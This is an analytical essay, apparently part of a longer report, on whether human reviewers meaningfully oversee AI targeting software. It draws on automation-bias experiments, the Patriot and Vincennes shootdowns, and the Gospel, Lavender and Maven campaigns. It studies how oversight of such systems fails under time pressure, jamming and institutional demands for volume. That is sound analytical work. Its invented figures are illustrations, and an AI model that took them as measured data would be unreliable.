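Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44% to 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the advice. Kahn and colleagues count a rejection whenever someone kept their first answer after correct advice, and the totals match the number of all such rounds, not just those where the first answer differed from the advice. The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

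### What military personnel did

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closest to testing a real targeting system. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when expected collateral damage was high. Explaining the software's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

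This is good evidence against the simple claim that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But distrusting software in general is different from spotting its mistakes, as the distrustful reviewer in the first table illustrates. If officers really did approve Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds each, orders and the demand for targets may explain it better than a natural trust in computers. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when procedures call for staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people responsible for those procedures are at fault.

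In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants in 2024 whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes. Holbrook's results fit this pattern. People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out 66% to 67% confident, while those who changed it had started at 49% to 50%. Reviewers are therefore likely to rely on software most in the cases they can't easily check themselves.

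Advice can also shift how people value lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. About half of each group moved towards it (20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human). When the adviser then recommended sparing civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so it's unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway. Still, it suggests that a commander's view of what harm is excessive may depend partly on the most recent recommendation, whether it came from a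 person or a machine.

Senior officers don't seem to trust AI unconditionally either. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions, and reported the results in *AI, trust, and the war room*. The officers trusted AI more when its use was non-lethal, when humans kept some control, and when there was international oversight. The survey measured their attitudes and didn't test how well they would catch an error.

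### Does a person with AI beat either one alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly on civilian tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). A *g* of 1 means a gap of about one standard deviation.

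People and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, AI classified pictures of birds with 73% accuracy and people with 81%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, AI scored 73% and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

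Teams of people and newer AI still do worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the analysis can't establish that dividing the work was the cause.

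Most of these experiments treat all mistakes alike, so their figures don't show that an accurate enough program should choose targets without a human reviewer. Overruling a correct answer about a hotel review is as bad as accepting a wrong one. But if a targeting reviewer can only approve or reject, rejecting a correct target means the army loses a strike, while approving a wrong one may kill a family. A reviewer could therefore lower the team's overall accuracy and still save civilians. There is also no public evidence that any program is better than trained people at deciding who is a lawful target.

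Practice with feedback may help people work better with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 had conditions that gave participants the right answers during the task. When people got explanations from the AI without this feedback, the combination clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the range of uncertainty included zero. The link is only a correlation, because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally.

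Berger and colleagues add that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Since armies rarely find out when they have hit the wrong people, an analyst could approve targets for years and grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

### How far the simulations carry over to war

Holbrook and his co-authors caution that their task does not resemble military procedures, their participants weren't selected for military expertise, and the session wasn't especially stressful. People might be more careful if their decisions could kill someone, though being under orders might also make them more compliant. The aircraft tests lasted minutes, and people's habits may change after weeks of seeing a program get most things right. A volunteer who rejects the advice also doesn't have to explain to a senior officer why a target was removed from the list.

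So it would be a mistake to use the 58% or the 8.3% to forecast civilian deaths. The experiments are more useful for identifying what changes people's behaviour. Uncertainty, skill at the task and knowledge of the software's testing all look important. Deference also looks less automatic when the tests with military participants are considered alongside Holbrook's figures, but the cadets and volunteers in those tests were not working under the conditions a targeting team faces in its third week of a war.

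### Fourteen minutes per target

Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran. If a hypothetical ten teams split 1,000 targets evenly and worked for 24 hours without a break, each team would have 14.4 minutes per target. If meals, briefings and handovers took a quarter of that time, 10.8 minutes would remain. One lawyer reviewing all 1,000 targets over the full 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each.

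The times in the next table are also invented, but they give an idea of what would fit.

| Check | Time needed | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the date of the entry and search the no-strike list | 2 minutes | Old information or a protected site |
| Compare a recent image with the label | 4 minutes | A new fence and a playground |
| Search maps and websites for the address | 4 minutes | A school, clinic or business |
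| Read the intelligence behind the label | 40 minutes | A weak source or a contrary report |
| Watch the site for a day | 24 hours | Families who come and go |

The first three checks take ten minutes, so a team with 14.4 minutes would have 4.4 minutes left to think. Those checks would probably have exposed the error at Minab, where commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the data was old. But a team with 4.4 minutes left has no time to question the intelligence itself.

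Teams can spend more time on some targets than on others. If a team gives 80 easy targets eight minutes each, it has 40 minutes for each of the remaining 20. But it is hard to decide which targets are easy. If the team relies on the program's confidence score, the errors with the highest scores will get the shortest checks. Giving a few randomly chosen "easy" targets the full 40 minutes would help show whether the sorting works.

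Commanders can also start from the time a proper check takes and work out how many targets the staff can handle. If a check takes an hour, ten teams working around the clock can complete 240 a day. To attack more targets than that, commanders need more reviewers or must accept weaker checks. Human Rights Watch argues that if a force's own choice of AI leaves too little time for verification, the force can't use the shortage of time as an excuse. This argument is less persuasive when an enemy launcher is about to fire, because the enemy has created much of the time pressure.

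Witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). How reviewers use their time also depends on the display they work from and on their superiors.

Suppose approving a target takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation that takes ten minutes. A reviewer with 14.4 minutes per target who rejects one would use most of the time meant for the next. Designers could require reasons for both decisions, or for approvals only. They could also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has formed a view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this, citing a study in which similar measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals. But their own participants answered before hearing from the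 robot, and most still reversed their answer when the robot disagreed. Answering first probably helps more if the reviewer also has evidence to defend the answer.

Even a good check can fail because of rank. A sergeant who doubts a target may have to contradict both the software and a senior officer who wants the strike. According to the War on the Rocks commentary, what matters most is whether an institution treats judgement as an obligation or as friction to minimise. A command that praises teams for the number of targets they clear is, in effect, treating judgement as friction.

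Time pressure and fatigue make reviewers even worse. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues didn't improve the performance of alert participants. With the cues, detection didn't decline as people tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms, so a tired reviewer's confidence isn't a good reason to skip a second check.

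### People without a machine: Kabul, August 2021

Defenders of targeting software reply that people also make terrible mistakes without it, and the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 is a strong example. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it would involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

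They followed one car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He collected colleagues, stopped at the office and loaded containers of water to take home. Analysts interpreted the stops as contact with Islamic State and the containers as explosives. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

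The military at first defended the strike, then admitted on 17 September that everyone killed was a civilian. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. He also found video showing a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though he said this was easy to miss in real time.

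Eight hours is more than thirty times the 14.4 minutes in the earlier example, so time alone doesn't make a check effective. Watching for longer can make people more certain without making them more accurate. An errand is evidence of an attack only if a bomber is more likely to run it than an ordinary driver. Suppose the analysts judged each of five errands to be twice as likely for a bomber and treated them as independent evidence. They would multiply the odds of an attack by 32. But if aid workers run such errands as often as bombers do, the odds shouldn't change at all.

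Software might not have done better. A program trained to look for suspicious stops could also have flagged Ahmadi, and the analysts might then have taken the flag as confirmation. To find out whether software does better than analysts, an army would have to test both on the same cases, including ordinary drivers and known attackers.

### What a reviewer needs

Human Rights Watch lists training, information, time and procedures as preconditions for real judgement. A targeting reviewer needs more information than a percentage beside a name, including something that didn't pass through the program, such as a recent image, an original intercept or a second source. The reviewer also needs to know how old the data is, how often the program has been wrong about this kind of target in this kind of place, and what evidence contradicts the program's assessment.

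The time allowed for a review must depend on the checking the target needs. If the reviewer can't finish, the target should stay off the list until someone can. The reviewer must be able to keep it off without a superior's permission, because someone who can only approve targets, or who must persuade a colonel before rejecting one, isn't really deciding.

A commander can use reviewers' approval rate as a partial test of whether they are really making decisions. If the program is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers approve 98% of its nominations, they approve at least 8 of every 10 wrong targets. A lower approval rate doesn't prove that the checks are good, since reviewers who tossed a coin would approve only about half. A better test is to slip files with known errors into the queue, as airport security services do with images of weapons, and remove them before anyone can act on them. If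 the reviewers catch 12 out of 50, their review stops only about a quarter of errors like those.

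## Cancelling an attack that has begun

Even when a reviewer approves the right target, a crowd may walk into the area while the missile is in the air. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, but this article doesn't specify who must cancel one, so it applies to the crew as well. A tank driver who sees families sheltering under the bridge he has orders to destroy can't assume that headquarters allowed for them. He has to hold his fire, at least until they leave or somebody confirms the order. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive is harder for him than recognising a mistaken target, because he may not know what the bridge is worth to the wider operation.

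The duty to cancel covers only what becomes "apparent" to the attacker, so an army could seem to escape it by switching off the camera. The best answer to that is the separate duty of constant care, which arguably requires attackers to keep watching where they can. States haven't agreed that a person must make the decision to cancel, so a program that recognised a crowd and steered the weapon away might satisfy the wording of the duty to cancel.

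Cancelling an attack takes a sensor that shows that something has changed, somebody who notices it, a working link to the weapon and enough time. By its own account, NATO had all of these in April 1999, when a pilot attacking a Yugoslav radar noticed a church nearby after launching his weapon and steered it into the woods. The same month, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy was military. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, then cancelled them after reports of civilian vehicles. By then, NATO had already attacked the convoy several times.

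### Twenty seconds in a dive

A supervised autonomous weapon attacks unless somebody stops it in time, and the supervisor may have only seconds to do so.

Suppose a small armed drone circles over a road, recognises a military truck of a certain type and dives at it. During the 20-second dive, a bus pulls up beside the truck. The times below are invented.

| Step | Alert supervisor, good link | Busy supervisor, poor link |
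|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the screen | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| The supervisor notices a change | 3 s | 8 s |
| The supervisor recognises a bus and decides to stop | 4 s | 8 s |
| The supervisor presses the button | 1 s | 1 s |
| The command reaches the drone | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| The drone turns far enough away | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 12 s | 24 s |

The alert supervisor can save the passengers only if the bus arrives in the first eight seconds of the dive, and the busy one can't save them at all, even though the drone has a stop button and someone assigned to press it. Supervising several drones makes this worse, because someone who watches ten screens in turn, for three seconds each, looks away from each one for 27 seconds, which is longer than the dive.

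A faster link would save the alert supervisor a second at most. The drone's designers could save far more time by making it circle again after selecting a truck, so that the supervisor has half a minute before the dive starts. Air defence crews seldom have that option, because the time they have depends on how soon the incoming missile will hit.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system was among the first American weapons to use in combat what CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, calls "lethal autonomy". Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

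On 22 March a British Tornado was beginning its descent towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

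The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was likely to fire.

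The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew launched the missile themselves, so they accepted a wrong classification rather than failing to stop a weapon that was acting alone. They would have had the same minute to supervise the system if it had been firing automatically.

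The other aircraft was the US Navy jet that a Patriot misclassified as a ballistic missile and shot down, killing its pilot. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in that phase of the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down roughly one in 20,500. If enemy targets are rare enough, nearly a fifth of a weapon's engagements can be against friendly aircraft even though it leaves 99.995% of friendly flights alone.

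In a summary report, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of them did any damage. The panel accepted that a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks. But Iraq's attacks were sparse and the sky was full of friendly aircraft, so the panel wanted operators to have more control.

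Giving the crews more control would have achieved little unless they were also taught how Patriot could fail. Hawley found that a series of tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but the developers hadn't fully fixed the problem and the army hadn't covered it in crew training. People are already prone to automation bias, and the army's training reinforced it. A supervisor who has never heard that the computer can mistake an aircraft for a missile has little reason to spend a minute checking when time is short. Hawley quotes the army's inquiry, which called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

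Central Command judged the crew that shot down the Tornado less harshly. It found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, American Forces Press Service (2004) reported. That is probably fair to the crew, who had a minute to decide, using rules, criteria and training that others had years to get right.

### The Vincennes in 1988

Fifteen years earlier, an American crew had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew shot down the airliner with two missiles.

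Kahn and her co-authors write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. But in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, points out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It did accurately record the airliner's height, speed and transponder code.

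The crew's first error was to label the airliner an F-14 fighter. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen soon after take-off, but he had to move the range setting of the device that read transponder signals by hand. He left it on the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and the device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He mistook the code it received for the airliner's, and that code matched one that Iranian F-14s used.

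Then crew members began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was climbing the whole time, and had reached 12,950 feet when the ship launched its first missile. Several of them later remembered its height as about 7,800 feet. The ship's radio warnings had given heights of 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet as the airliner approached. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct heights on his console, but he relied on what his colleagues were shouting. The captain's large screens couldn't show height in real time.

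Medical specialists who advised the inquiry thought "scenario fulfillment" might explain this. Once the crew were sure that an F-14 was attacking, they may have unconsciously distorted new data to fit that belief. They had some reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the airliner didn't answer the warnings.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew about the aircraft for roughly the last four minutes, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a fouled gun. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, judged that the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide. The airliner was ten nautical miles away when the first missile launched and eight when it hit. At 383 knots, the airliner covered that distance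 in about 19 seconds, which would have left almost no time to correct a mistake after launch.

Some people nearby had doubts. One officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge the warning. On the frigate USS *Sides*, two crew members took the contact for a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat, though partly because it would pass far from his own ship.

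The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's system. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the crew would have treated any unidentified contact as hostile. Crist and Fogarty seem more likely to be right. The captain had already refused to fire at 20 miles because the electronic evidence was missing, which suggests he might have waited again if he had been told correctly that the aircraft was climbing.

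Fogarty found no negligence. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the secretary of defense agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would face discipline, and that the navy would change the displays and give operators psychological tests. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. All the reviewers were American, and they worked without the flight recorder or wreckage, so their account of the crew's errors is more convincing than Crowe's view that Iran bore the main responsibility.

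Advice to trust the computer more would have helped the *Vincennes* crew but done harm in Kuwait. A quick check of independent information would have been more useful in both cases. The *Vincennes* crew needed to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and the Patriot crew needed the air picture that other units already had.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

A loitering munition is a weapon that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target. Some models, such as the American Switchblade and the Israeli Harop, send back video and let the operator break off the attack. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, can attack without an operator's approval.

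At first, a person steered most small attack drones in Ukraine by video all the way to the target. Jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, where the drone is low and its signal is weak. Terminal guidance lets the drone continue without the link. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows that patch of the image and steers the rest of the way. Such a drone isn't quite an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target.

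Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such automation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are broad estimates from a war in which heavy jamming hampers manually flown drones, so the gain would probably be smaller with a clear signal or a very skilled pilot.

The hit rate measures weapon accuracy, so a drone that strikes the marked vehicle counts as a success whether the vehicle is carrying shells or a family. If pilots mistakenly mark ten civilian vehicles in every 100 targets, raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% increases the average number of civilian vehicles struck by 100 drones from 1.5 to 7.5. If the pilots stop once they have destroyed as many military vehicles as before, the civilian toll stays the same and they use fewer drones.

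*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer sees a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. Nobody has shown that anyone reassessed the site before the later missiles landed. When a drone has locked on to a truck and lost its link, its pilot cannot act on any reassessment.

### Kherson: a clear picture and a working link

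Russian drone pilots attacking Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian positions, could see whom they were following on live video and could have cancelled their attacks. The UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that Russian forces had been using small drones against civilians in the region since July 2024, killing almost 150 people and injuring hundreds. The drones struck people on foot and in cars, as well as ambulances. The commission concluded that the attacks were war crimes and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians.

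These weapons were accurate, and people guided them. The attacks show that human control is not enough to make an attack lawful, but they provide little evidence about whether software would choose targets well. The drone's camera recorded much of what the pilot saw, so the video can help prosecutors prove what was apparent to the attacker, which is usually hard.

### When the link is jammed

Supporters of guided weapons argue that a crew can divert one at the last moment, whereas nobody can call back an artillery shell. The case of the NATO pilot who steered a bomb away from the church supports this argument. But a crew can divert a weapon only while the link to the weapon works, and an enemy has good reason to attack that link.

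Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 attacks should be cancelled after launch because civilians appear, and that supervisors would notice 80% of these cases in time if the link worked. The table compares a link that works 95% of the time with one that works 30% of the time. It also compares two ways of programming the weapon to respond when the link fails.

| | Link works 95% of the time, weapon continues if it fails | Link works 30% of the time, weapon continues if it fails | Link works 30% of the time, weapon aborts if it fails |
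|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped out of the 20 | 15 | 5 | 19 |
| Lawful attacks lost to link failure | 0 | 0 | 686 |

Aborting when the link fails protects civilians best, but it also lets the enemy defeat most of the weapons with a jammer. An army under pressure will be tempted to let the attack continue instead, and terminal guidance exists so that a drone can keep going without its pilot.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, treat limited bandwidth, delays and unstable signals as normal in military operations. They think that close human control assumes machines with little autonomy, and propose "meaningful human command" instead. Commanders would set the purpose and limits in advance, much as they do for subordinates who may be out of contact. This approach accounts realistically for jamming, and limits on area and time can prevent a good deal of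 harm. But a good lieutenant who sees a bus pull up beside the target will usually realise that the commander wouldn't want him to fire, whereas a drone will hold off only if its software can recognise the bus and somebody has programmed it to stop.

Commanders can often predict when they will lose the link to a weapon. If they expect jamming, they should estimate the harm as if nobody could recall the weapon, and they shouldn't count the option of diverting it late as a precaution. A drone that continues without its link may be acceptable against a gun in an empty field, but over a busy street the commander may have to wait, use a different weapon or set the drone to abort if the link drops, even if that means losing the target.

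## More strikes and the record of civilian harm

An army can kill fewer civilians per strike and still kill more in total by striking more often. In the earlier invented example, better software cut civilian deaths from 0.85 to 0.58 per strike, or from 85 to 58 over 100 strikes. At the lower rate, the total would return to 85 after about 146 strikes and rise above it with any further strikes.

The break-even point depends only on the two rates. Dividing 0.85 by 0.58 gives about 1.47, so total deaths stay below their earlier level until the number of strikes has risen by about 47%. Software that halves deaths per strike can offset a doubling of strikes, but a 10% cut can offset a rise of only about 11%.

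This assumes that the extra strikes are as careful as the first hundred. That is optimistic, because commanders tend to attack the most valuable and best-documented targets first, and the same staff have to check the additional ones. If each extra strike kills an average of 0.8 civilians instead of 0.58, the force passes its old total of civilian deaths at the 134th strike instead of the 147th.

The proportionality rule doesn't limit the total civilian harm in a campaign, because commanders apply it to each attack separately. A force could obey the rule in every strike and still kill more civilians than it did the year before. A higher total from air strikes isn't always a worse result, since some of the extra strikes may replace shelling or street fighting that would have killed more people.

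### Why cheaper targets lead to more strikes

When analysts need days to prepare a target, the number of analysts limits the number of strikes. Faster preparation can lead to more strikes, much as the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. Staff who need a week to prepare each target will spend it on a senior commander or a missile battery. Once preparation takes only a few minutes, junior fighters become worth listing too, as reportedly happened with Lavender.

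The main reply is that speed may shorten a war. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American officials value the Maven Smart System because it lets them disable Iranian forces faster than Iran can rebuild them. In a hypothetical 100-day war, a force makes 10 strikes a day that kill an average of 0.85 civilians each, and ground fighting and shortages kill another five civilians a day, for a total of 1,350 deaths. If software lets the force make 30 strikes a day at an average of 0.58 deaths each, 22.4 civilians die each day from all causes. The force would then have to win within 60 days to keep the total below 1,350.

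Speed could also let a force wait. If staff know they can find a commander again tomorrow, they can hold fire today while his children are in the car. But the people giving the orders decide whether to wait. The program that reportedly alerted Israeli officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home could presumably have alerted them when he left.

### The Gospel and the bombing of Gaza

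The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, is an Israeli program that recommends targets, mainly buildings, whereas Lavender marks people. *A mass assassination factory* (Abraham, 2023), published in +972 Magazine, described the program, relying largely on unnamed intelligence officers. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said of the May 2021 war that the army had at times produced only 50 targets a year in Gaza but could produce 100 in a day with the new systems, as Common Dreams recounts.

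A hundred targets a day for a year would be 730 times the old output. If strikes rose as much, no improvement in precision could offset the increase, but an army doesn't strike every target it produces. By its own counts, the Israeli military struck more than 5,000 targets in 51 days in 2014 (roughly 100 a day), 1,500 in 11 days in 2021 (roughly 136 a day), and 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023 (roughly 430 a day).

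Israel was already using the Gospel in 2021, when it struck only about a third more targets a day than in 2014. The daily pace tripled after October 2023, when Israel's war aims and its rules on civilian deaths had also changed. The software probably made the new pace possible, since an air force can't strike 430 targets a day without a long list of them, but it doesn't explain why commanders wanted that pace.

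One of Abraham's sources compared the work to a factory, where staff had no time to examine targets closely and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Another said that the number of civilian deaths the army would accept in an attack on a senior official had risen from dozens to hundreds. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology who wrote about the investigation for the AI Now Institute, points out that the sources described looser limits on both non-military targets and expected civilian casualties. The program and the permissive rules were in use at the same time, so the death toll can't show how much either contributed.

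Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 15,000 dead by 1 December 2023, most of them women and children, and more than 70,000 by late 2025. The ministry doesn't separate civilians from fighters. The ratio of its early count to the 15,000 targets, about one death per target, is unreliable because the dates don't match, some people died in ground fighting, and the army struck some targets more than once.

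The officers say that many of the deaths were expected and had little to do with software errors. "Nothing happens by accident," one said, in an extract published as Longreads' *A mass assassination factory* (2023). He claimed that the army knew exactly how many civilians it would harm in every home. That is probably too confident, since forecasts elsewhere have been bad at accounting for people indoors. Still, if commanders expected and accepted most of the deaths, better target recognition could have prevented only some of them.

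In a hypothetical case, an army bombs 100 men at home, ten of whom it has wrongly marked as fighters, and each bomb kills ten bystanders. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, including the ten misidentified men. With perfect identification, the army would bomb only the 90 real fighters and kill 900 civilians, 11% fewer. If it still misidentified ten men but refused any strike likely to kill more than two bystanders, at most 210 civilians would die.

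### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The American campaign against Iran began at a much higher pace. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven. US forces had hit 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. If US forces struck about 1,000 of the first day's targets, their pace fell to about 410 a day over the next eleven days and about 290 a day after that.

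Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus that cites Reuters. The totals differ partly because a strike is not the same as a target. By mid-March, for example, Israel had made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. "Supported" could mean that Maven suggested a target, ranked it, chose a weapon or only displayed a map showing a target someone else had chosen. Each of these could affect civilians differently.

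The Pentagon has been more open about how much its staff used the software than about the results. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next during the campaign, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the software had produced. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, argued that people and machines checking each other could "drastically reduce the errors". That may be right, but he gave no error rate for people or machines.

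The volume of work may have caused mistakes. Someone familiar with the target database told the Post that the number of targets moving through it could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible. Staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. If this left less time to update older entries like the one for Minab, the error rate per strike rose along with the number of strikes, and together those lower the break-even point.

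Speed hasn't ended the war so far. Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. By July, Admiral Cooper of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war can't refute the idea that speed saves lives, since nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone. But anyone who uses that idea to justify a high number of strikes now has to explain why so many fast strikes haven't ended this war.

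A force that runs out of targets on its list can also be tempted to lower its standards, as Lavender's users said happened in Gaza. There is no public evidence that Central Command has done so.

Nobody has published an official total of civilian deaths. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a group that documents abuses in Iran, had recorded 1,701 by April, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase 'precision strikes' absurd* (2026). An Iranian official later said nearly 7,200 people had been killed, 623 of them children, according to Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026). That figure also covers the June 2025 war and isn't a count of civilians.

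Dividing 1,701 deaths by 13,000 targets gives 0.13 deaths per American target, and the true figure for recorded deaths would be lower because Israel caused some of them. Careful planning may partly explain why the figure is so low for such an intense campaign, but the mix of targets may also explain it. The White House's list included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets, and many air defence sites are away from homes. The activists could also count only the deaths they managed to document, and the war continued after April. AlaaElDin and Singh (2026), in *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*, report that Iran's health minister said a single night of American strikes in September had killed 18 people. The Iranian Red Crescent said four people had died at a wedding.

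The average also depends heavily on a few disasters. The UN mission's counts for the attacks on Minab and Lamerd add up to 177, about a tenth of the activists' total of 1,701, if that total includes them all. A force could harm few civilians in thousands of strikes on radars and launchers, and a single strike based on an outdated file could still account for most of the harm on its record. If the force used new software in one month of such a campaign and not in another, the difference in civilian harm would mostly depend on which month included that strike.

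### Somalia before and after Maven

For Somalia, unlike Gaza and Iran, the same group counted strikes and deaths in the years before and after a targeting program arrived. According to Katrina Manson's book, American special forces began using Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes Shabibi's full article and gives the figures, and Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes the article's wording for the minimum of 79 deaths.

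| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

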